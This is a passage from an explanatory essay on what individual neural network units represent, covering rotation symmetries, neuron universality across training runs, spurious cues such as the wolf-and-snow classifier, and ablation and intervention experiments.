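cat output = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

car output = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

Substituting the new hidden values into the cat output gives 0.64x₁ + 0.48x₂ + 0.36x₁ − 0.48x₂, which simplifies to x₁. The car output simplifies to x₂ in the same way.

| Picture | Hidden units before | Hidden units after | Outputs in both networks |
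|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Car only | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 1, 1 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1, 1 |

The two networks give the same outputs for every input, so they have the same error on any set of pictures. But h₁ responded only to cats before the rotation, and now it responds to cats at 0.8 and cars at 0.6, much as U does. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, but that doesn't distinguish the networks, because the squares of the weights add up to 4 in both.

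Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that the hidden activity of a linear network can be changed in any way that the later weights can undo, including stretching as well as rotation, without changing the output. As an illustration, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden activity form the shape of an elephant when plotted, while the network still did its task as well as possible.

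They also looked for extra requirements that would determine the hidden activity. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs is enough. Resistance to small random changes in the weights does rule out many codes, including the elephant. For example, if a hidden unit's activity is ten times larger than it needs to be, any random change in its outgoing weight has ten times the effect on the output. But this requirement fixes only how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs, and a rotation doesn't change those similarities. The two networks in the table are equally resistant to random weight changes, so even this requirement gives no reason to prefer the one with separate units for cats and cars.

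### What activation functions rule out

Most hidden layers have an activation function, which makes it much harder to rotate the hidden values without changing the output. Suppose we add a ReLU to the hidden units in the rotated network. For a picture of a cat, the hidden values of 0.8 and −0.6 become 0.8 and 0. The cat output is then 0.64 instead of 1, and the car output is 0.48 instead of 0. The later weights can no longer undo the rotation because the ReLU has replaced the −0.6 with 0.

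*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which changes to a layer's units can pass through various activation functions. For several common functions, including ReLU, *Relative Representations* (2024) limits these changes to reordering the units and rescaling each one. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that smooth functions such as GELU, which is common in language models, don't allow rescaling, and that the only rescaling tanh allows is a change of sign. None of these changes would make a unit that responds to cats respond to both cats and cars.

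An ordinary activation function acts on each unit separately, which gives single units a special status that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. That status comes from the activation function, not the training objective. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with small networks trained with the usual objective of reproducing pictures. Bird designed activation functions that act along other directions, such as 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. After training, the hidden activity clustered around some of those directions and didn't line up with single units. The networks were very small, but Bird removed other likely influences, so the experiment is good evidence that the activation function was the cause.

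Nor does an activation function leave only one possible set of units. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units that has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two solutions:

- Network A has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is h₁ + h₂.
- Network B has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both |
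|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

In network A, one unit responds to "only the first input" and the other to "only the second". In network B, one responds to "at least one" and the other to "both". Both networks perform this task perfectly, so the objective gives no reason to expect one pair of units over the other. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on the same task from random starting weights and got six different solutions, which fell into two families. The pattern of which inputs produced similar hidden activity in one family was almost unrelated to the pattern in the other.

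Larger networks can compute the same function in even more ways. We could give a cat and car classifier two extra units that respond identically to submarines, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their effects would cancel for every picture, so adding them would not change the value of the objective. Theiss and colleagues prove that, with enough spare units, additions like these can make a ReLU network's hidden activity on a set of test inputs look almost exactly like that of a network that does something entirely different.

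Rotation is also still possible in language models, in the list of numbers passed from one block of layers to the next, which doesn't go through an activation function. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the activation functions inside the blocks don't interfere because the weights leading into a block cancel the rotation before the activation function applies, and the weights leading out restore it.

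In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated the hidden state of the language model LLaMA-2 so that they could store its numbers in less memory. Before the rotation, a few positions in the hidden state had far larger values than the rest, and afterwards none did. Rounding the numbers later changed the model's output slightly, but the rotation itself did not. Even so, if a researcher had described what each position responds to, those descriptions would no longer apply after the rotation.

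### The same training from different starting weights

The algebra shows that a network could have different units and perform just as well, but training might still produce the same units every time. One way to check is to train a network several times from different random starting weights and see whether the same units appear in each run.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it best. From that correlation they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons. The difference would be about zero if single neurons matched no better than mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its average difference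 was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold in the medium-sized GPT-2, and 4.2% did in the small one. Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe. For example, some responded to a particular letter, and one responded to medical text.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and changing it affects the count considerably. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a follow-up on the small GPT-2, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) counted 5.7% of neurons as universal at 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The large majority had no close counterpart at any of these thresholds.

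More recent work by Dravid and colleagues, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, uses a rule without a threshold. It counts two neurons as a match, or "Rosetta neurons", if each is the other's best match in the other network. The table gives the matches between two training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at four sizes:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches after training | Share | Matches before training |
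|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

There were few matches before training, so the matches mostly aren't a by-product of the counting rule. Larger networks have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The shares aren't comparable with those for GPT-2, because a mutual best match can be fairly weak.

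Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by a shortage of neurons. The most useful features each have a nearly dedicated neuron in every run, while the rest share neurons in combinations that vary between runs. This fits their finding that matching neurons respond more selectively than the others, and that the gap widens in larger models. When they ranked a collection of code by the activity of one matching neuron that responds to JavaScript, the ranking picked out the JavaScript almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for choosing at random.

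So we can predict some units from the objective and the training data together, particularly those that respond to one common and useful thing, but these are a poor guide to units like U. If we retrained U's network, there might be no unit that responds to both cats and cars, even if the new network classified every picture the same way.

### Wolves and snow

Output units look much easier to interpret because each has a label. If a network's designers use one output for wolves and another for huskies, the wolf output seems to represent wolves.

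In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed classifier. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then used these photographs to train a simple classifier, in effect a single output unit, on top of a ready-made image network to tell the two animals apart. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

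The training pictures couldn't have prevented this. Let s be 1 if there is snow and a be 1 if the animal looks like a wolf. In all 20 pictures, s and a have the same value as the label. Any output of the form

output = k × s + (1 − k) × a

therefore has an error of zero, for any value of k. With k = 0 the unit tracks wolves and with k = 1 it tracks snow. The difference would show only in pictures where the animal and the background don't match. For a wolf on grass the output is 1 − k, and for a husky on snow it is k.

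*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) explains that an objective determines the best possible prediction only for inputs that can occur in the data. If the error is squared, for example, the best prediction is the average label for that input. The objective leaves the network's response to any other input open.

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the answers were wrong, for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Only 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had influenced its answer, 25 did.

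The wolf classifier doesn't show how common the problem is, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose the pictures to cause it. Better evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. It had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the collection.
2. Alter each photograph very slightly, so that people see no difference but the classifier puts it in a different category, chosen at random. A dog might now get the answer "cat".
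3. Give each altered photograph the classifier's wrong answer as its new label.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels, and test it on ordinary ones.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, full of dogs labeled "cat" and trucks labeled "frog". But the new classifier classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95% for a classifier with normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image in a category got the same wrong label, so the visible object was a reliable clue to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on this version still got 44% right.

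The classifier must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also worked on real cats. Photographs of cats therefore contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice or use. An ordinary classifier can use these patterns too, because the objective rewards anything that predicts the label.

The implications for what an output represents are less clear. Snow has nothing to do with being a wolf, so it seems natural to call Ribeiro's classifier a bad wolf detector or a decent snow detector. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found do go with cats in ordinary photographs, much as whiskers do, so a cat output that relied on them might represent cats, by means that we find strange. In both cases, though, the designers chose the label "wolf" or "cat" for what they wanted the output to detect, and the label isn't evidence of what the unit responds to.

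### Sentiment in a text predictor

Sometimes a unit clearly tracks something that is not part of the training objective. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 hidden units solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They later used the hidden units to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and sorted 92.3% correctly with a single unit, compared with 92.9% with all 4,096. Holding that unit at a high or low value while the network was writing also made its reviews positive or negative.

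Tracking sentiment helps predict the next character in a review, because "I sent it" is more likely to continue with "back" in an angry review than in a happy one. The objective, given these reviews, therefore explains why something in the network tracks sentiment, but not why a single unit does so. A pattern spread over hundreds of units would have predicted the next character equally well.

Later tests suggest that the sentiment neuron is less special than it first seemed. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest found that a classifier sorted reviews almost as well without it, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units also did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. Other units must therefore carry plenty of information about sentiment. But these tests measured how well an outside classifier could read the units, and they don't contradict the finding that changing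 this one unit changes what the network writes.

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model that predicts text has to distinguish "the man" from "the men". It could mark both singular and plural nouns, or mark only the plural and treat everything else as singular. Both methods would lead to correct verbs, so the training objective doesn't determine which one the model learns. The 2026 paper *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia is closer to marking only the plural. Removing features for "plural" from its hidden state made the model use singular verbs, and adding them made it use plural verbs, while features for "singular" had less effect. Two larger models gave similar results.

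### One word at a time, or several

A small change in a task's demands can change what each unit responds to. In 2014, Bowers and colleagues trained networks to hold words in short-term memory and recorded from the hidden units as if they were neurons. According to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a network that had to store one word at a time learned units that each responded to many words. When it had to store several words at once, it learned units that each responded to only one word. Bowers gives the example of unit 89, one of 200 hidden units, which responded only to "cot".

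Bowers and colleagues think the selective units avoid a confusion that arises when patterns mix. Suppose a network has four hidden units and uses a pair of them for each word:

- "cat" activates units 1 and 2
- "dog" activates units 3 and 4
- "pen" activates units 1 and 3
- "cup" activates units 2 and 4

Each word has its own pattern, so the code works well for one word at a time. But storing "cat" and "dog" together activates all four units, and so does storing "pen" and "cup", so the activations don't show which pair is stored. Using one unit for each word would avoid this ambiguity. Sharing units caused the same problem in the toy models of superposition when several features were present at once.

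In both versions, the correct answer is the word or words that the network has just received. A researcher who looked only at the correct answers would have no reason to expect a unit to respond to "cot" alone in one network and to many words in the other. But a full description of the training would also include how many words the network receives at a time, since that is part of the task. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring what a unit represents from the correct answers alone, and weaker evidence against inferring it from everything we know about the training.

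Selective units can have causes other than the number of things a network must store. Bowers notes that deep networks often learn such units from items they see one at a time. In a 2017 experiment, Vankov and Bowers trained small networks on single items in several ways. Most learned mixed codes, but one that had to give the same answer to different photographs of the same person learned some units that each responded to a single face. Vankov and Bowers weren't yet sure whether this was because of the photographs or because many inputs shared an answer.

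### What the objective does settle

The objective still seems to be part of the evidence about content, because it fixes what counts as success. In the cat and car network, for example, we can rotate the hidden units however we like, but we can't make both of them equal to x₁ + x₂. The hidden layer would then be in the same state for a cat as for a car, and no later weights could recover the difference. The objective therefore requires the layer as a whole, but no single unit, to distinguish cats from cars.

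Comparisons between whole layers also suggest that training produces some common structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the structure shared by 162 trained image networks with the structure shared by untrained ones. The untrained networks had some structure in common, presumably because they received the same pictures, but it was very different from what the trained ones shared.

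*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over how far this agreement goes. Some researchers think increasingly capable networks are converging on one representation of the world. Others think their representations match only in which inputs are close neighbours. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sides are using measures that differ in strictness, and that the evidence so far doesn't rule out the broader agreement. But rotating a layer doesn't change the distances between inputs, so even perfect agreement on those distances wouldn't tell us what any single unit responds to.

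Theiss and colleagues point out that people usually build larger networks for harder tasks, and that the extra units restore the range of possible codes that the harder task had narrowed. This weakens another version of the reply, which is that realistic tasks are so hard that few codes could succeed at them.

The objective is more informative in combination with the network's weights. On a theory that bases content on training, what matters is how each unit's responses reduced the error, and we can calculate this for the two networks in the rotation example. Suppose the cat output is 0.1 too low for a picture of a cat, or the car output is 0.1 too low for a picture of a car. The push on a hidden unit is the shortfall multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight to that output:

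| Picture | Push on h₁ and h₂ before the rotation | Push on h₁ and h₂ after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.10, 0 | +0.08, −0.06 |
| Car | 0, +0.10 | +0.06, +0.08 |

Only cats push h₁ up before the rotation, but both cats and cars do afterward. If both versions of the network continued training, then under the theory h₁ could be for cats in the first and for both cats and cars in the second, even though the objective, the pictures and the errors are the same. The difference comes entirely from the unit's outgoing weights.

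## What the rest of the network does with the unit

On one view, what a unit represents depends on what the rest of the network does with its activity, so its outgoing connections are the main guide to its content. Millikan similarly bases a signal's content on whatever uses the signal. On this view, a unit whose activity the rest of the network doesn't use represents nothing, no matter how selectively it responds.

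### Two sets of conditions

Freiesleben gives two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept:

1. The part is active when the network receives instances of the concept.
2. Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. Researchers check the first condition when they name a unit from its response profile. U meets that condition for both cats and cars, so whether it represents either one depends mostly on the second.

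Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test whether the activity carries information about a property, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the activity. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher changes the activity so that probes can no longer read the property as confidently but can still read other properties. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives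 "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but not because it lost the information about number, since "was" is also singular.

Conversely, the test for misrepresentation is whether changing the activity corrects an error. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activity to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

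*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close variants of the first two and drops the third. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation by itself explains a system's success or failure, so a test of whether something is a representation needn't mention mistakes. That may be right if we are asking only whether a state represents anything. But for U, we are asking which of several contents it has, and those contents differ mainly in which activations would be mistakes.

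### One response profile, two networks

Suppose U has the same incoming weights in two networks, and so the same response profile. Each network also has a unit W that responds to wheels. W is 9 for cars and bicycles and 0 for everything else, including cats.

In the first network, the only later unit that reads U is a cat detector:

cat detector = ReLU(U − W)

This network recognises cars through other units that don't read U. The second network has the same cat detector, but it also has a car detector that reads U:

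car detector = ReLU(U + W − 10)

| Picture | U | W | Cat detector (both networks) | Car detector (second network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Car | 7 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fox | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If we remove U from the first network, the cat detector stops responding to cats, and car detection doesn't change. By Freiesleben's conditions, U represents cats there. If we remove U from the second network, it stops detecting cats and cars, so that network uses U to detect both. A list of the pictures that activate U could not show this difference.

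### Ablating, forcing and swapping

Researchers have three main ways to test what a network does with a unit. Ablation fixes the unit's activity at zero or at its average, and shows whether the network's output depends on the unit's normal activity. Forcing holds the unit at a high value when nothing in the input would activate it, and shows whether its activity is enough to produce an effect. Swapping runs the network on one input but gives the unit the activity it had for another, and shows whether the difference between the two inputs affects the output through that unit.

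Here is what these interventions do in the second network. The results for the cat detector also hold in the first.

| Intervention | Cat detector | Car detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cat picture, U set to 0 | 8 → 0 | stays at 0 |
| Car picture, U set to 0 | stays at 0 | 6 → 0 |
| Tulip picture, U forced to 8 | 0.2 → 8 | stays at 0 |
| Bicycle picture, U forced to 8 | stays at 0 | 0 → 7 |
| Car picture, U copied from a cat picture | stays at 0 | 6 → 7 |
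| Car picture, W copied from a cat picture | 0 → 7 | 6 → 0 |

Someone who forced U on only for pictures of tulips would conclude that it means "cat" in both networks. U's use for cars appears only when W is also active, as it is for pictures of bicycles. Copying U's activation from a cat picture into a car picture has almost no effect, because it is nearly the same for both. U helps the network distinguish cats and cars from everything else, but the network uses W to distinguish cats from cars.

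Swapping has limits that the table doesn't show. Harding points out that the two inputs should differ only in the property of interest. That is possible for sentences, where "he" can be changed to "she" and nothing else, but much harder for photographs. The method also assumes that the network represented the second input correctly. If it didn't, the researcher will copy a mistake and take it for the normal content.

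### Does U misrepresent cars?

Harding's test suggests that if U represents cats in the first network, its very frequent responses to car fronts aren't errors, because correcting them wouldn't improve the output. Lowering U from 7 to 0.2 for a car leaves the cat detector at 0. For a fox, lowering U from 3 to 0.2 also lowers the cat detector from 3 to 0.2, which improves the output, so U misrepresents foxes as cats.

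This result depends on W. Suppose a car's wheels are hidden, so that W is 0. The cat detector is then at 7, and correcting U would help. It would be odd if the same activity in U were a mistake only when the wheels were hidden. We could avoid this by treating U and W together as the representation. High activity in U with none in W would stand for a cat, and a car with hidden wheels would put the pair into that state by mistake. When both units are active, the pair is in a different state, and there is no mistake about a cat.

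This solution implies that almost no unit represents anything by itself, because nearly every unit in a network sends its output to units that also receive input from others. A second unit can also correct the first without changing what the first is for. If someone wired a smoke alarm to stay silent while the toaster is on, its sensor would still be there to detect fires, and toast would still set off the sensor by mistake.

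Nobody designed U for a purpose, though, and the sums in the first network fit two descriptions of it equally well. U might represent "cat" and respond to cars by mistake, in which case W corrects the error, or it might represent "cat or car" and respond correctly to both, in which case W rules out the car.

For a car, the cat detector's sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Raising or lowering U slightly would leave the output at 0, so the network's error on cars does not cause training to change U. As long as W is working, U's response to cars is neither useful nor harmful. Unless that response was useful earlier in training, a theory based on function would not count cars as part of U's content, so "cat" is the better answer for the first network. Drawing this conclusion requires knowing the network's history as well as its current connections.

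### Do selective units matter more?

Real networks have too many connections to trace by hand, so most of the evidence comes from ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network relies more on its selective units than on the rest. They set units to zero one at a time, measured how much the network's error on test pictures increased, and compared the increase with each unit's class selectivity index, which is based on the category that activated the unit most.

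Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.095 between a unit's selectivity and its importance in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. In a network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several categories. They warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

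The experiment measured importance by the error over all categories, which puts selective units at a disadvantage. If a unit matters for only one of ten categories, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points, even if the network loses that category completely. Removing a unit that matters moderately for all ten can easily lower accuracy more. The experiment is good evidence that selective units aren't especially important to the network as a whole, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant for the things they respond to.

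### Beds, snow and doors

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but measured accuracy for each category separately. One of their networks, a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, had a unit that responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

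The two results are compatible because there were so many categories. The test had 200 pictures of each kind of place, 73,000 in all, so getting every picture in one category wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The network recognized about 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms, out of a net drop of roughly 150 correct classifications.

Removing single units also lowered accuracy for categories other than beds. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points and affected fountains and hot springs too. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points for at least one category when removed. Removing the five most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made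 almost no difference. More selective units tended to cause larger drops in their worst-affected category.

The largest of 365 changes will look impressive partly because there are so many to choose from, so we should interpret these drops with some caution. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also point out that the category with the largest drop wasn't always the one the unit was selective for. But chance wouldn't explain why a unit that responds to beds matters most for youth hostels and bedrooms.

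These results did not persuade Freiesleben. He puts the typical loss for a category at about 8%, and notes that 37 units in one network match the concept "airplane". He thinks removing all 37 would probably reduce the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes only slightly.

An experiment on groups of units gives some reason to doubt that prediction. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied another network that recognises places, which had 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of place, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing would score 50%. These are the results for ski resorts:

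| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts reduced accuracy over all 365 categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This small drop was typical, since removing a category's 20 most important units left overall accuracy at 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and used new pictures to test the effect of removing them, so they didn't pick units that happened to matter only for the test pictures.

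The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow unit alone lowered performance by 9 to 10 points. This makes it very plausible that the network uses the unit's response to snow. But the table includes these units because removing them hurt performance, not because of what activates them. The experiment doesn't show what removing every unit that matches "snow" would do, so Freiesleben's prediction about aeroplanes could still be right.

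Bau and colleagues also intervened on a generator, a network that produces images from random numbers. Its units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" is one that is active where the finished picture will have trees. When the researchers removed 20 tree units from a generator of outdoor church scenes, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network generated the parts of the buildings that the trees had been hiding.

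The researchers then forced 20 door units on at chosen positions. This added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, and the door's size and style depended on its position. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the other units are doing. The same is true of U, which produces "cat" in a picture of a tulip and "car" in a picture of a bicycle. The experiment is strong evidence that the network uses the door units to draw doors, but weaker evidence about any single unit, because the researchers changed 20 at a time.

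### Training for or against selective units

Removing a unit shows how much a finished network depends on it, but the network might have learned to do without such units if it had trained differently. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total = ordinary error − α × average class selectivity

If α is positive, training favours units that respond to one category. If α is negative, it discourages them. These are the results for a network called ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 training runs for each setting:

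| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as for 0 |
| 5 | Higher than for 0 | About 25% |

Discouraging selectivity slightly improved the network's performance, while strongly encouraging it severely harmed it. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level lowered accuracy by only two points.

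Discouraging selectivity in single units might have just moved it into weighted mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that maximum also fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved. In those last two layers, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the setting. Information about categories may have to be easy to read there because the output comes next.

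These experiments show that an image classifier doesn't need units that respond to one category, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. Such units may also help a network learn, even if it doesn't need them later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important during the first few passes through the training data.

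A unit can have low class selectivity without being polysemantic. A unit that detects fur responds to cats, dogs and bears, so its selectivity for any one category is low, but it still detects only one feature. Networks with low selectivity might contain many such units. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to selectivity for features rather than categories.

### When other units take over

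A common objection to ablation is that several units in a network may have the same function. Suppose U and a copy of it both output 8 for cats, and the network reports a cat if their sum is more than 5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 8, so the network still reports the cat. By Freiesleben's second condition, neither unit represents cats, although removing both would make the network miss every cat.

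*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units in an image network carried some of the same features. Performance could recover to within four percentage points even after the network lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. So if ablating a unit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

Removing units in groups helps, as it did with the sense-selective neurons in GPT-2. But a layer of 512 units has more than 130,000 possible pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Zhou and colleagues built their groups one unit at a time, always adding the unit whose removal did the most further damage. This method could miss two units that duplicate each other, because removing only one of them does nothing.

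Harding suggests looking at what happens in the next layer, before later parts of the network compensate for the change. This would help if the compensation happens further on, but not with the two copies of U, because the next unit adds them together.

Forcing has the opposite weakness, because too many interventions can produce the same effect. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to control language models by changing their internal activity, describes two cases from 2024. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 patterns of activity, all at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code. Mack and Turner found 200 independent patterns that each affected whether a model treated a request as harmless. According to the survey, these results might be due to flaws in the methods, or the models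 might represent some concepts in many ways.

These were patterns over many units, but the same problem applies to single neurons. If forcing a neuron on makes a model write about cats, its activity is enough to produce that behaviour, but the model may not normally use that neuron when it writes about cats. The evidence that it does is stronger if ablating the neuron also removes the behaviour.

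### Putting the network in an unusual state

Another objection is that an intervention may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. The damage might then come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of information. Harding notes that such effects can grow as activity passes through more layers.

Even the choice of a "neutral" value is difficult. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting it to zero, although the average sounds gentler. One possible reason is that the average may be an unusual value for the unit. U's average activation in the mixed collection used earlier is about 0.7, but no kind of picture typically produces that level, and most produce a level close to zero.

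Swapping avoids some of this because each unit gets a value it had for a real input, but the combination of values can still be unusual. If we copy W's value from a cat picture into a car picture, the wheel unit is off while the rest of the layer responds to a car. Harding recommends comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. If a random change does just as much harm, the result is weak evidence about the property the researcher had in mind.

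The kind of harm an intervention does is often more informative than the amount. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about the frog. A stroke might stop it from catching prey, but that wouldn't show that the damaged cells represented prey. It would be much better evidence if stimulating the right neurons made the frog snap at a worm that wasn't there. By this standard, the door and ski resort examples are convincing because the changes were so specific.

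### Uses joined by "or"

A complete list of what a network does with a unit may contain unrelated things, just as a response profile can. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it mainly affected the network's recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. If the unit's content were whatever it helps the network to recognise, it would mean "ambulance, tow truck or pop bottle". In this case, what activates the unit is a better guide to its content than what the network uses it for.

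That unit is not unusual. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a nameable concept were the ones that mattered for many categories. This makes sense, since snow or a wheel can be a clue to many things.

We could say instead that a unit's content is whatever it contributes to all of its uses. The sign unit indicates that there is a sign, which helps with both ambulances and bottles. But this rule is less satisfying for U in the second network. Both detectors need U to be high, and a high U indicates only that the picture shows a cat or a car. U would then have the single content "cat or car", whereas according to the argument from training it had two functions, because it helped to raise two different outputs.

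The rule works for the sign unit because ambulances and bottles share a feature that explains why the same activity helps with both. If cats and cars share no such feature, "cat or car" only lists U's uses, and two separate contents describe U at least as well.

Which description we choose also depends on what counts as the user. For Baker and colleagues, the user is whatever process uses the state to perform a given task, so one state can have several users. If each detector is a user, U can represent cats for one and cars for the other. When the picture shows a car, both detectors receive the same 7, and whether that 7 is a mistake would depend on which detector we consider.

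## Replacing the neuron with a direction or a learned feature

If U can represent cats for one detector and cars for another, perhaps we should ask what U represents in combination with other units, rather than alone. Both detectors also take input from W, the unit that responds to wheels, and telling a cat from a car requires the activity of both U and W.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, defends a strong version of this reply by considering two ways to understand distributed representation. One is that each unit stands for a set of things, and the active units together pick out whatever belongs to all their sets. U might stand for cats and cars, and another unit for cats and bears, so if both are active, the picture shows a cat. Each unit would then have a definite but broad content. Duede objects that this assumes what it is supposed to show, namely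 that each unit has a content someone could specify.

On the other view, every unit helps to represent everything, even when its activity is zero, and only the whole network represents anything. A change to a single weight slightly changes how the network handles every input. Adding one training example, or just repeating the training, changes what each unit contributes. Duede concludes that we have no good reason to expect single units to have specifiable meanings.

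This conclusion is about what to expect before looking, and experiments can overturn it. In Bau and colleagues' ski resort test, removing a few units greatly reduced accuracy on one category but hardly changed overall accuracy. If every unit mattered about equally for everything, the damage would not be so concentrated. Duede is also asking whether parts of a network correspond to parts of the world, as symbols on a map do. Duede accepts that networks have internal representations in the looser sense of states that guide behaviour.

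### Directions

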